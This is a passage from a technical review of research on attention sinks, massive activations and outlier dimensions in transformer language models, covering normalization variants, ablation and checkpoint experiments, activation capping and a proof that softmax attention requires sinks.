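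Sandwich normalization is harder to reconcile with the idea that outliers keep training stable. In Sun and colleagues' comparison of normalization methods, it gave the best perplexity even though activations were much smaller. In Qiu and colleagues' gated-attention experiments, it also lowered perplexity from 9.2 to 7.4 in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with too high a learning rate. The rescaling account could still hold if the remaining outliers are large enough to do the rescaling.

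### Giving the network another way to rescale

If networks grow outliers in order to rescale, they should grow fewer when they can rescale another way. Qiu and colleagues tried two substitutes. One, PreAffine, multiplies each channel by a learned number before normalization. A channel with a value of 5 and a multiplier of 20 affects RMSNorm as a value of 100 would, but the residual stream contains only the 5.

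GatedNorm adds a gate after normalization:

y = RMSNorm(h), and y′ = σ(W₂ · SiLU(W₁ y)) ⊙ y

W₁ compresses the vector to 16 numbers, and W₂ expands them into one gate per channel. The network can now turn channels down directly. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the gates add only 3.7 million parameters.

| Model | Largest activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
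| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm, sigmoid in the feed-forward blocks | 280 | 1.948 |

Gated attention mostly removes sinks and massive activations, so the 2,800 in the second row comes mainly from outlier dimensions. GatedNorm reduces these too. With both gates, using a sigmoid in the feed-forward blocks no longer hurts performance, as the rescaling account predicts.

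But the differences in loss are tiny, and Qiu and colleagues report one run for each. Wang's three seeds at 350 million parameters show how much such comparisons can vary. The drop in the largest activation is much clearer than any gain in performance.

A variant of GatedNorm uses one gate for the whole vector, so it can change only the vector's overall size. This reduced outliers about as much as separate gates for each channel, which supports the idea that outliers control scale. But the model performed about as well as it did without the gate, so the benefit of the full GatedNorm probably comes from adjusting channels individually, which a single outlier can't do.

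GatedNorm's advantage was larger in a model with 24 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. GatedNorm raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8, although one mathematics benchmark accounts for more than a third of the gain. After 4-bit quantization, the scores were 50.9 without GatedNorm and 53.4 with it. PreAffine scored 53.0 before quantization and 49.8 after, perhaps because large values still appear inside the normalization step.

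### Two conflicting results for DynamicTanh

If the rescaling account is right, DynamicTanh should harm training, because it doesn't let any channel rescale the others. Qiu and colleagues found that it did serious harm, but Sun and colleagues found no harm.

| | Sun and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2 billion |
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 120 billion |
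| Peak learning rate with RMSNorm | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
| Peak learning rate with DynamicTanh | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Largest activation with RMSNorm | 3,818 | 6,000 |
| Largest activation with DynamicTanh | 153 | 73 |
| Change in loss with DynamicTanh | about −0.01 | +0.25 |

The learning rate may explain much of the conflict. Qiu and colleagues tried four rates with DynamicTanh, and only the lowest, 0.0005, worked. Their RMSNorm model used a rate almost nine times as high. Some of the gap in loss may therefore come from slower learning rather than from the missing rescaling. Training an RMSNorm model at 0.0005 would test this, but they don't report doing so.

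Arguably, the harm of missing rescaling is that training fails at high learning rates. That would be a real disadvantage in their setup, but less so in the other. Sun and colleagues also trained RMSNorm models at higher learning rates, and the best reached a perplexity of 10.0, the same as DynamicTanh at a learning rate of 0.0003.

The two results also involve different amounts of rescaling. The DynamicTanh model of Sun and colleagues has a sink rate of 61%, so it can still rescale through softmax. Its success shows only that a network can do without rescaling in the residual stream. Qiu and colleagues class their plain DynamicTanh model as having neither kind of rescaling, but they don't report its sink rate. When they added gated attention, the model trained stably at higher learning rates, and its loss was only 0.08 above that of the gated RMSNorm model. With gates after DynamicTanh as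 well, the gap to the corresponding RMSNorm model was 0.02.

Other studies suggest that how well DynamicTanh works depends on the amount of training data and the depth of the network. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares it with RMSNorm in models with 64 million parameters. With only 1 million tokens of training text, DynamicTanh reached a loss of 6.8, against 9.3 for RMSNorm, because it limited memorization. With 118 million tokens, it did worse than RMSNorm, at 4.3 against 3.6. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes DynamicTanh as fragile in deep networks and proposes a version that keeps the inputs to tanh within a range where the function doesn't level off.

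*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that a similar function, based on the cumulative normal distribution, outperforms both RMSNorm and DynamicTanh on images, speech and DNA. The paper attributes the gains mostly to better generalization rather than a closer fit to the training data. Better generalization may help less in language model pretraining, where most text appears only once or a few times.

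Transformers can train well without outlier-driven rescaling in the residual stream. The 7-billion-parameter DynamicTanh model did, as did the "Outlier Protected" models of He and colleagues, which don't normalize block inputs. The subtitle of *A Unified View*, which calls such rescaling essential for training transformers, is therefore too strong as a general claim about the residual stream. Qiu and colleagues have better evidence for a narrower claim, that some training recipes depend on outliers unless the network has another way to rescale. They leave open why training needs such rescaling.

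## When does the network come to rely on them, and when does that become fixed?

Trained networks rely heavily on their massive activations, on the sink token and, in most models, on their outlier dimensions, but very little on any single sink head. There is much less evidence on when this reliance begins. In two studies that removed outlier dimensions at successive checkpoints, removal began to hurt performance after about 4% of training and did more harm as training went on. No one seems to have run comparable tests across checkpoints for sinks or massive activations.

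### What removal costs in a finished model

The most severe case is LLaMA2. Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear (four values in the 7-billion-parameter model and two in the 13-billion one). Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell to 37% in both models, slightly below the roughly 40% expected from random guessing. In the larger model, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 5,729. As with any zeroing before a normalization step, some of this damage may be spoofing.

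For the BERT family, *BERT Busters* zeroed the normalization parameters of one or two outlier channels in every layer. In BERT-base, this changed 48 of about 110 million parameters and raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing the 48 parameters at the positions with the largest biases, regardless of channel, raised it only to 3.42. The damage therefore depends both on the size of the parameters and on whether they belong to the same channel throughout the network.

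Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran the widest comparison, reported in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, another version of *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*. They zeroed the outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight models and measured how often each model still predicted the next word of a Wikipedia passage. These dimensions feed directly into the next-token scores, and zeroing some of them doesn't rescale the others, so the test avoids the normalization problem.

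*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) zeroed the largest activations in several small models. It calls them massive activations, but in Pythia the large values occur at every token, so they are closer to outlier dimensions.

| Model | Set to zero | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4 massive activations | Accuracy, five benchmarks | 69.0% | 36.8% |
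| LLaMA2-13B | 2 massive activations | Accuracy, five benchmarks | 71.9% | 37.5% |
| BERT-base | 2 channels, all layers | Loss | 2.30 | 4.53 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2 channels, all layers | Loss | 1.99 | 7.85 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest activations | Next-token accuracy | 41.2% | 21.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 last-layer channels | Next-word accuracy | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 last-layer channels | Next-word accuracy | 49.9% | 32.2% |
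| Gemma 2 9B | 6 last-layer channels | Next-word accuracy | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT 13B | 4 last-layer channels | Next-word accuracy | 42.7% | 42.5% |

In every row, zeroing the same number of ordinary channels or activations changed accuracy by less than 0.7 points or loss by about 0.01.

The last two rows show outlier dimensions that the network barely relies on. OPT's outliers are the most extreme of the eight models, averaging 29 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 10 in Pythia 12B. But their effects on the token scores almost cancel out, so removing them lowers performance by only 0.2 points. An outlier's size alone therefore doesn't show that the network relies on it. Some definitions exclude such dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues, for example, count a channel as an outlier only if removing it also does at least five times the usual damage.

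The damage from removing a channel can also depend on the task. Puccetti and colleagues tested BERT-base on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, and CoLA, where it judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Removing channel 308 lowered the score by 23 points on STS-B but only 2 on CoLA, while removing channel 381 lowered it by 4 points on STS-B and 22 on CoLA. When they repeated the test over five fine-tuning runs, the average drops showed the same contrast, but some results varied widely. With both channels removed, the STS-B score averaged 36, with a standard deviation of 15.

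### Why single sink heads are cheap to remove

Barbero and colleagues found that leaving the sink token, BOS, out of a small model's input can also do serious damage. One might expect the heads that attend to BOS to be just as important.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* tested the effect of removing one head at a time from Gemma-3-4B (272 heads), Llama-3.1-8B (1,024) and Qwen3-4B (1,152). Removing a head with very high attention to BOS barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The larger drops came mostly from removing heads that attend little to BOS, although Llama's early layers were a partial exception.

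The results are consistent because removing a head and removing its sink have very different effects. In the earlier example with tokens BOS, A and B, an idle head with a strong sink adds only about (0.02, 0.03) to the residual stream, and deleting the head removes just that small vector. If BOS is removed instead, the head splits its attention equally between A and B and adds (0.5, 2), which is more than 50 times as long. Removing the sink also affects every idle head at once.

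Removing many sink heads together does little harm on some measures but a lot on others. When *Garbage Attention* pruned 12.5% of the heads from Qwen3-4B, starting with those that attend most to BOS, the average on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 64.9% to 64.3%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to 32%. At a ratio of 25%, Llama-3.1-8B lost 4 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks, and its perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Another method, which chooses components by their weights and activations, raised perplexity only to 10.8.

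A head that looks expendable may still be useful on some inputs. For example, one Llama 2 head matters for computer code but not for Wikipedia text. Testing on MMLU questions would probably not reveal such a head's contribution.

### Removal at successive BERT checkpoints

To learn when reliance begins, researchers have to repeat the same removal test during training. *BERT Busters* tracked the size of the normalization parameters during pretraining but didn't remove the outlier at any checkpoint, so it can't show when reliance began in that run.

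Puccetti and colleagues ran removal tests on public checkpoints of a BERT-base model trained for 2 million steps. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI and then removed the model's two outlier channels, 218 and 674. They report that these two channels are the outliers at every checkpoint. This can't be true at step 0, where no channel stands out because all the normalization parameters are equal.

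Removing channel 218 clearly lowered accuracy after step 80,000, or 4% of training. The damage grew until about step 1 million, as the intact model's accuracy rose to 83.5% and accuracy without the outliers fell. After that, the damage varied a lot between neighbouring checkpoints, and accuracy without the outliers slowly recovered a little.

Removing channel 674 alone, by contrast, had no clear effect at step 80,000, and Puccetti and colleagues think it became important only later. A network can evidently start relying on two outliers at different times.

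This series has two weaknesses as a record of pretraining. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network while the outliers are in place, so it may itself make the network rely on them more. Early checkpoints also have less accuracy to lose, so removing the outliers would appear to do less damage at the start even if the network already depended on them.

### Removal at successive Pythia checkpoints

Macocco and colleagues tested 15 checkpoints of Pythia 12B without fine-tuning. At each one, they identified the last layer's outlier dimensions and set them to zero. The table shows eight of the checkpoints. The third column gives the number of that checkpoint's outliers that are also outliers in the finished model.

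| Step | Outlier dimensions | Also in the final set | Accuracy | Accuracy after removal | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 0.0 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% | −0.1 |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% | 0.4 |
| 5,000 | 42 | 12 | 32.4% | 30.7% | 1.7 |
| 8,000 | 35 | 9 | 34.4% | 32.1% | 2.3 |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% | 3.3 |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% | 5.4 |
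| 143,000 (end) | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 8.7 |

The network had outlier dimensions before it relied on them. At step 4,000 it had slightly more of them than the finished model, but removing them worsened performance by only 0.4 points, less than 5% of the eventual effect. By step 5,000 the effect had quadrupled. Between steps 5,000 and 64,000 the number of outliers halved while the effect of removing them tripled, so the falling count did not mean that the network relied on them less.

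Accuracy with the outlier dimensions removed was 34.3% both at step 16,000 and at the end of training, 127,000 steps later. The intact model gained 5.4 points over the same period, so removing the outliers eliminated the entire gain. The improvement may still have come from other channels that learned to depend on the outliers, rather than from the outliers themselves.

The finished model's token scores support this explanation. Its 36 outlier dimensions raise the scores of common words such as "the" in nearly every context. When the model predicts a common word, they contribute about as much to that word's score as the other 5,084 channels combined. When it predicts a rarer word such as "States", the outliers still raise the score of "the", but the other channels outweigh them. Without the outliers, the other channels still lower the scores of common words, so the model predicts those words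 too rarely. The number of different tokens it predicts across the 50,000 test passages rises from 7,504 to 11,116.

The network favoured common words before it relied on outlier dimensions to do so. At step 500, it already predicted words such as "the" and "and" too often, but it had one outlier dimension, and removing that dimension changed nothing. Training seems to have moved this existing bias into a few channels and then adapted the rest of the network to them.

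The set of removed channels differs between checkpoints, so the series mixes changes in reliance with changes in which channels count as outliers. Removing the same 36 final channels at every checkpoint would separate the two. The series also covers only one training run and only the last layer, where most outliers differ from those in earlier layers.

Fahradyan and colleagues suggest another benefit of large activations that could develop during training: resistance to small, deliberately harmful changes in the input. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations cut the share of predictions that survived such an attack from 59% to 2%. In Pythia 1.4B, this resistance grew along with the activations, but that correlation doesn't show when the model came to rely on them.

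### Heads that become sinks stay sinks

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* gives the strongest evidence that attention heads become fixed as sinks. Once a head became a sink in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B or OLMoE, it remained one at every later checkpoint, whichever threshold Xu used. Between the checkpoint where sinks first appeared and the end of training, the number of sink heads grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. These counts appear to be based on a stricter threshold than the percentages given earlier.

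Induction heads are much less stable. Xu compared the first group of induction heads in each model with the final group. Only about a third of the heads in at least one group were in both. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE almost completely lost the induction pattern, but in OLMo the group changed only because new heads joined.

Some former induction heads became sinks, so Xu tested whether they still contributed to induction. The test measures how often the model correctly continues a repeated pattern in artificial texts.

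| Heads removed | Later role | Change when induction heads first appear | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Pythia heads | Sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| One OLMoE head | Sink | – | −0.3 points |
| Another OLMoE head | Finds earlier copies of the current token | – | −3.1 points |

The heads that became sinks no longer mattered for induction. The head in the last row also lost its induction pattern but remained useful, because finding an earlier copy of the current token is one step in continuing a repeated pattern. These results come from very few heads, and by the end of training the models got only 4–5% of the answers right, so removing a head could not lower accuracy by much. As a control for each removal, Xu removed random heads from the same layers, and both results for sink heads were within the range of those controls.

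The test measures only induction, so it doesn't show that these heads had become useless. But it helps explain how a network can contain hundreds of sink heads and rely little on each one. Some of them used to do something else, and other heads have since taken over that work.

A possible reason sink heads don't revert is that a strong sink weakens the gradients that could undo it. If u is the gradient arriving at a head's output o, the gradient on the score of token j is

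∂L/∂sⱼ = aⱼ (vⱼ − o) · u

In the example with BOS, A and B, aⱼ(vⱼ − o) for token A is about (0.55, −0.11) when all three tokens get equal attention. With a strong sink on BOS, it is about (0.013, 0.006), almost 40 times shorter. Even if A has become useful to the head, training now gives the head only a weak signal to attend to it. Adam partly compensates for small gradients, though, and nobody has tested whether this weak signal explains Xu's result.

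The result may also not hold in general. Xu's checkpoints are far enough apart that a head could have stopped being a sink and become one again between two of them. In the model Peng and colleagues trained, the sink moved off the first token for a long time before returning, so many heads must have changed their sink, at least temporarily.

### Which channels carry the massive activation

The channels that carry massive activations also settle early. McClendon and colleagues found that in the finished Pythia-410m, the three channels with the largest activations at the sink token (357, 130 and 966) had been the top three since about step 4,000, or 3% of training. The same three were also the largest on each of ten unrelated texts. In the group's own 51-million-parameter model, the largest channel was first 221, then 308 and finally 207, which remained the largest from about step 5,000 of 40,000.

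As in the smaller model, which channels win depends on the random seed:

| Pythia-410m run | Three largest channels at the sink token |
|---|---|
| Default seed | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The three runs have no large channels in common, as one would expect if each of the model's 1,024 channels had the same chance of becoming large. The number of large channels also varies between runs, from one to three. Still, the set becomes fixed early in training in each run.

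At step 8,000, only the top places in the ranking were settled. The channel in fourth place later collapsed, and the ranking was only moderately correlated with the final one. McClendon and colleagues couldn't find what separates the channels that last from those that collapse. AdamW's updates pushed both groups to grow, and the strength of the push overlapped between them.

After it was settled which channels were largest, they kept growing relative to the rest. Between step 16,000 and the end of training, the top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%, so that they almost entirely determined the token's direction. The remaining channels together fell from 67% of the vector's length to 10% (the square roots of 0.45 and 0.01).

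The leading channels gained about 2.9 times as much activation as the other channels lost, and the token's total size rose and then fell. The leading channels therefore did not simply take over a fixed amount of activation from the others.

### Removing one channel or three

McClendon and colleagues found these channels to be redundant at an early checkpoint, step 16,000. Removing one of the top three lowered attention to the first token, averaged over all heads and layers, by 0.004 to 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08.

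This experiment measures whether the sink depends on the channels. It doesn't measure how much the model's predictions get worse, so it can't show when the model comes to rely on massive activations. It also uses one text and one checkpoint, at which the three channels made up only 55% of the token's squared length.

Repeating the test at later checkpoints would be useful, but the results would be hard to interpret because zeroing the three channels also causes normalization to enlarge the others. It enlarges them by a factor of about 1.5 at step 16,000 and would enlarge them by about 10 at the end of training. The damage from zeroing could therefore grow during training even if the network's reliance on the massive activation stayed the same. The tests would need to control for this rescaling, for example by holding the RMSNorm or LayerNorm divisor at its value before zeroing.

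### Three different dates

A structure's development involves three separate events: it appears, its carriers become fixed, and removing it starts to harm the model's performance. No single model has known dates for all three, for either sinks or massive activations.

| Structure and model | Appears | Carriers settle | Removal becomes costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive activations, Pythia-410m | About step 1,000 | Top three by about step 4,000 | Not measured |
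| Sink heads, Pythia 1B | Between steps 512 and 3,000 | Existing sinks stay, new ones join until the end | Not measured |
| Last-layer outliers, Pythia 12B | Steps 2,000 to 4,000 | After step 64,000 | About step 5,000, still growing at the end |
| Outlier dimensions, BERT-base | Not measured | Same two channels reported throughout | After step 80,000 of 2 million |

Pythia 12B came to rely on outlier dimensions long before the set of those dimensions stopped changing. At step 16,000, removing them already lowered performance by 3.3 points, but fewer than half of them were still outliers at the end of training. Even at step 64,000, half of the final 36 were not yet outliers. The network can apparently rely on a function while the channels that perform it are still changing, much as induction continues while the heads that perform it are replaced.

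Massive activations did not follow this order in Pythia-410m, where their main channels settled much earlier. The last-layer outliers directly favour common words, while massive activations mark the sink token in the middle layers. Networks may begin to rely on the two at different times.

A locked-in structure may still be reversible. OLMoE's sink heads remained sinks through trillions of tokens of ordinary training, but that training wasn't designed to change them. A different loss, a new architecture or direct intervention might do so. Even BERT's strong reliance on its outlier dimensions isn't permanent, because fine-tuning without them nearly restores performance.

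McClendon and colleagues predict that if someone suppresses individual sink channels, the sink will re-form on others, and they say the seed experiments confirm this. Those runs show only that the sink can form on different channels when training starts from scratch. By step 4,000, the rest of the network has begun to adapt to the existing sink channels, and moving the sink to others may be much harder than forming it there from the start.

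## Does training rebuild them when they are blocked or removed?

Training rebuilds a deleted massive activation, at least in a small model. Capping activations can make training fail, and softmax attention provably must form sinks to do one kind of task accurately. But other networks train well with their extreme values kept small, so these experiments on particular designs don't establish what every transformer needs.

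### Zeroing and doubling a channel

McClendon and colleagues disturbed the massive activation partway through training. They made three copies of a checkpoint of their 51-million-parameter model. In the first copy, they multiplied the weights that write into the massive channel by 0 or, in another version of the test, by 2. They had to change the weights in every layer because many layers write into that channel. In the second copy, they did the same to a random channel whose writing weights had about the same norm, and they left the third unchanged. All three copies then trained for another 200 to 300 steps on the same batches at a constant learning rate.

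The untouched copy is needed because the massive activation may already be growing or shrinking at that point, so a doubled channel that shrinks might have shrunk anyway.

Training rebuilt the massive activation after zeroing, and pulled it back down after doubling in the part of the run where the activation was declining. Both responses were stronger than those of the random channel. This comparison matters for zeroing because weights at zero can only move away from zero, so any channel would regrow somewhat. Weight decay doesn't explain the drop after doubling, which also occurred without decay. At this model's peak learning rate, decay would remove less than 2% of a weight in 300 steps.

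The regrowth is better evidence that the trained network relies on the massive activation than that networks need one. By the time of the test, the rest of the network has adapted to the activation, so restoring it is probably the quickest way to repair the damage. A network that had never had one might not need to build it.

The test also can't show whether another channel would take over, because the zeroed weights were free to change and the original channel could regrow. McClendon and colleagues did not test what happens when that channel is held at zero while the rest of the network keeps training.

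### Controlling for size

McClendon and colleagues recognized that the random channel was not a fair comparison, because weights of the same length can produce very different activations. Doubling the weights behind an activation of 45 adds 45 to the token's vector, while doubling equally long weights behind an activation of 2 adds only 2, which leaves much less for training to correct.

They therefore compared two disturbances that raised the sink token's rms by the same amount, to within 3%. One doubled the massive channel alone, and the other multiplied the 16 largest channels by a smaller common factor. The first changed the direction of the token's vector 11 times as much as the second, yet within 300 steps training removed nearly the same share of the extra rms, 73% in the first case and 71% in the second. When they disturbed a small random channel instead, training undid only about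 20% of the change.

So training seems to respond to the size of the whole vector, regardless of which large channels contribute to it. But the 16 channels include the massive one, so the test doesn't compare it with other channels of equal size. The matched figures also cover only doubling, not zeroing.

The massive channel's low normalization gain was also not unique to it. Its gain fell from about 1.0 to 0.69 during training, but the eight largest channels all had gains between about 0.65 and 0.84, while the median for the other channels was about 1.25. The drop therefore doesn't show that training compensated for that one channel in particular.

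These controls work only if the model has other channels of similar size. In fully trained Pythia models, a few channels are far larger than all the rest, so the results may not apply to those models.

### A separate stream for the output

Massive activations might exist because the residual stream has two conflicting uses. Blocks use it as working memory, and the network also reads its final prediction from it. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested this idea by giving each token two streams, a scratch stream D and an output stream C. The input to each block is

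u = RMSNorm(D + μ ⊙ C)

where μ is a small learned factor for each channel. The block writes its result into D, where it can also erase old content. The network then adds a processed copy of D to C:

C ← C + c · P(D)

Here c is a learned number between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map that initially leaves D unchanged. Blocks can add to C but can't erase anything from it, and by the end of training the network predicts from C alone. If the conflict caused the outliers, C should not contain any.

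The table shows the models with 290 million parameters. The second column gives the average size of the largest channel divided by that of the median channel. The third gives the share of layers in which the same channel is the largest, and the last compares that channel's size at the first token with its average over all tokens.

| Model and stream | Largest channel / median | Same channel largest | First token / average |
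|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 92% | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 50% | 0.13 |
| Split, scratch stream | 17.8 | 50% | 2.63 |
| Split, output stream | 7.0 | 58% | 3.36 |
| Split, output stream, additions penalized more | 6.3 | 96% | 4.69 |

The output stream did develop an outlier, as did the output stream of a 160-million-parameter model, where the ratio was 13. Vemula concludes that training rebuilds the outlier in whichever stream the model uses for its output, which suggests that the outlier has a function.

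Copying is a simpler explanation. C is a sum of processed copies of D, so an outlier in D reaches C unless P learns to filter it out. If D is (20, 1, 1, 1) in two successive layers, and the network adds half of it to C each time, C also becomes (20, 1, 1, 1). In the experiment, channel 22 was the largest in both streams. Blocks still read mainly from D, through standard softmax and RMSNorm, so the usual reasons for an outlier in D remained.

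Vemula also penalized additions to C six times as strongly, and the outlier became more persistent. Vemula takes this as a sign that the network depends more on the outlier. But if C changes less from layer to layer, the same channel will tend to remain the largest.

The standard model is also an odd baseline. Its largest channel is no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which makes it more like an outlier dimension than a massive activation. This means the split model was not restoring a first-token feature that the standard model had. Each setting had only one run. The 290-million-parameter models also predicted text worse than the smaller ones (perplexity of about 56, compared with 41), so they may have been far from fully trained.

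The experiment shows that giving a network a separate output stream isn't enough to remove outliers, but other changes to the residual stream might work. In *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), massive activations appeared after the seventh layer of a pre-norm network, while a network that keeps several streams and combines them using attention had no significant ones.

### Capping activations during training

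Qiu and colleagues blocked large values in their 2-billion-parameter models by capping every value in the residual stream at a threshold throughout training.

| Attention | Cap | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970, with frequent spikes |
| Standard | 100 | – | Diverged |
| Standard | 10 | – | Diverged |
| Gated | None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
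| Gated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated | 10 | 10 | 1.960 |

Training with standard attention failed early when the cap was 100 or lower. A model with gated attention, which mostly removes sinks and massive activations, trained even with a cap of 10. Qiu and colleagues conclude that disrupting the sink mechanism causes most of the instability, and that outlier dimensions also help performance a little. The first conclusion has much better support, because the second is based on loss differences of 0.001 and 0.003 between single runs.

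In every capped run that finished, the largest activation ended at the cap, so training evidently kept pushing some values up to it. But the failed runs don't prove that the network needs larger values. All the capped runs used the same high learning rate, although the same team tried lower rates for DynamicTanh. A hard cap also interferes with learning, because its output is constant above the threshold and no gradient passes back through it there unless the software makes an exception.

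Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, had more success with a smooth penalty. They added this term to the training loss, averaging over all the values h that the blocks output:

0.01 · mean((h / 3)⁴)

Raising values to the fourth power makes the penalty tiny for moderate values and very large for extreme ones. In the smallest GPT-2 model, with a text of 1,024 tokens, a single value of 20 in one block's output adds about 0.000002 to the loss, while a single value of 3,000 adds about 1,000.

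They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Without the penalty, the largest activation during training ranged from 823 to about 33,000 across the models. With the penalty, it stayed below 20 in every model, and perplexity improved from 20.0 to 18.7 in the smallest model and from 13.8 to 12.4 in the largest. The gains at the two middle sizes are less reliable because the runs without the penalty collapsed and had to be scored from earlier checkpoints. The penalty also allowed models of up to 7 billion parameters to train successfully in an 8-bit number format in which training without it failed.

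The penalty weakened the outliers relative to other values, though the low maximum alone doesn't show this. Dividing the whole residual stream of a pre-norm network by 100 leaves the inputs to its blocks unchanged, so a network could satisfy the penalty by shrinking everything. Quantization is a better check because its effect depends on how large the outliers are relative to other values. When Liang and colleagues stored each array of weights or activations as 8-bit integers with a single scale, the standard 350-million-parameter model's perplexity rose from 16.8 to 1,491, while the penalized model's rose only from 15.2 to 16.5.

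Liang and colleagues call extreme outliers a mechanical artifact of training, partly because a trained Qwen model still produced values above 1,000 when its input was random noise. This test can't settle whether the network needs the outliers, since a constant that it needs would also appear whatever the input. The penalized models are better evidence because they show that GPT-2 models can perform well without extreme activations, although such models may still have attention sinks, as the V-scale models did.

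### A task that softmax can't do without a sink

Ran-Milo proves that any softmax model that is accurate enough on the task must have a sink, however it was trained. Every sequence in the task starts with BOS and contains one trigger token at a random position. Three coordinates of each token's vector mark it as BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining coordinates hold its content, which is all zeros for BOS and independent random numbers from a continuous distribution for every other token.

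The model must output the average of the tokens so far (excluding BOS) at the trigger, and zero everywhere else. For example, in one content coordinate, if BOS is followed by an ordinary token with value 2, a trigger with 4 and an ordinary token with 5, the correct outputs are 0, 0, 3 and 0.

Ran-Milo defines a model's error as its worst error at any position in any possible sequence. By the one-layer theorem, for any small numbers ε and δ, there is an error level η such that if a model's error is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ, BOS gets at least 1 − ε of the attention at every non-trigger position.

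The proof supposes that a very accurate model often gives some ordinary token a sizeable weight γ at a position where the output must be zero. It uses shorter sequences to show that other tokens cannot cancel this token's contribution to the output, so the contribution itself must be tiny. The value matrix must therefore shrink the token's vector to a length of roughly η/γ, which is about 0.004 when η = 0.001 and γ = 0.25.

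Because the content is continuous, the value matrix must reduce a whole range of tokens to almost nothing. Two of these tokens, z and z′, differ clearly in only one coordinate. When each is placed between BOS and the same trigger, the correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between z and z′, but almost nothing of either token is left to produce that difference. The model can still give the trigger a different weight in the two sequences, but this changes the output only along one fixed direction. The proof uses a coordinate for which such a change can't produce the right difference. The model must then make a large error at the trigger, which contradicts the assumption that it is accurate.

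One fixed value matrix has to keep the content of ordinary tokens for use at the trigger, so it can't also erase that content elsewhere. The model never has to output the content of BOS, so BOS avoids this conflict.

### How far the proof reaches

The result extends beyond softmax to any attention function that meets two conditions. The weights must always sum to at least some fixed positive number, and adding a token must never increase another token's weight. Softmax-1 and sigmoid attention fail the first condition, and the proof also does not cover heads with output gates.

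The theorem gives no threshold for the error, so we can't check whether a real language model is accurate enough for it to apply. Language models also learn by reducing their average error, not their worst error. A head that spreads its attention over many tokens may produce little noise on average, which could be good enough in practice but not in this task.

The models in the proof have no feed-forward blocks, normalization or residual connections. Ran-Milo trained somewhat more realistic models, with multiple layers and residual connections, on sequences of 16 tokens. In a model with two layers and two heads per layer, all four heads developed strong sinks. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, at least one head gave BOS almost no attention. This is consistent with the weaker theorem for deeper models, which requires only that a sink form somewhere in the model. Neither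 model formed sinks with ReLU attention.

Ran-Milo expects that penalizing attention to BOS without changing softmax would either make a model worse at such tasks or lead it to recreate the sink elsewhere. The experiments don't test this prediction. The proof covers only attention weights, so it doesn't show that any network needs massive activations or outlier dimensions.

### Functional or a removable artifact?

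Attention sinks and outlier dimensions can be useful in one design and unnecessary in another. The regrowth of a deleted activation and the failures under a low cap are evidence that some networks use these structures, while the penalized GPT-2 models and the sink-free designs show that other networks can do without them.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that their network used large activations early in training until learned multipliers had grown enough to replace them. In their 24-billion-parameter model with gated attention alone, outliers grew quickly early on and declined slowly as the learning rate fell. With PreAffine, which multiplies each channel by a learned number before normalization, outliers also surged in the first 10% of training but then shrank quickly. One multiplier eventually reached 7.2, while the gain that rescales the same channel after normalization was only 0.06. With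 GatedNorm, which provides another way to rescale, outliers did not surge.

The sink can also form on a different token when the usual one is missing. When Barbero and colleagues trained models without BOS, a slightly weaker sink formed on whatever token came first. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the processed position signals of the first two tokens. Attention to the first token fell from 56% to 3.5%, and the sink moved with the signal.

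If the large vector at the sink token serves a function, that might explain why a network needs the vector, but not why only a few channels carry it. Fahradyan and colleagues list this as an open question, although the experiments with Adam suggest part of the answer.

Trained models don't always use a substitute sink when one is available. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model with a learned sink like the one in GPT-OSS. In some heads, the learned sink absorbed most of the unwanted attention, but in others the first token remained the main sink. The developers left the learned sink out of their final design. In the small models of Gu and colleagues, by contrast, learned keys almost completely replaced the first token as the sink. So the persistence of a sink beside a substitute doesn't prove that the substitute couldn't replace it.

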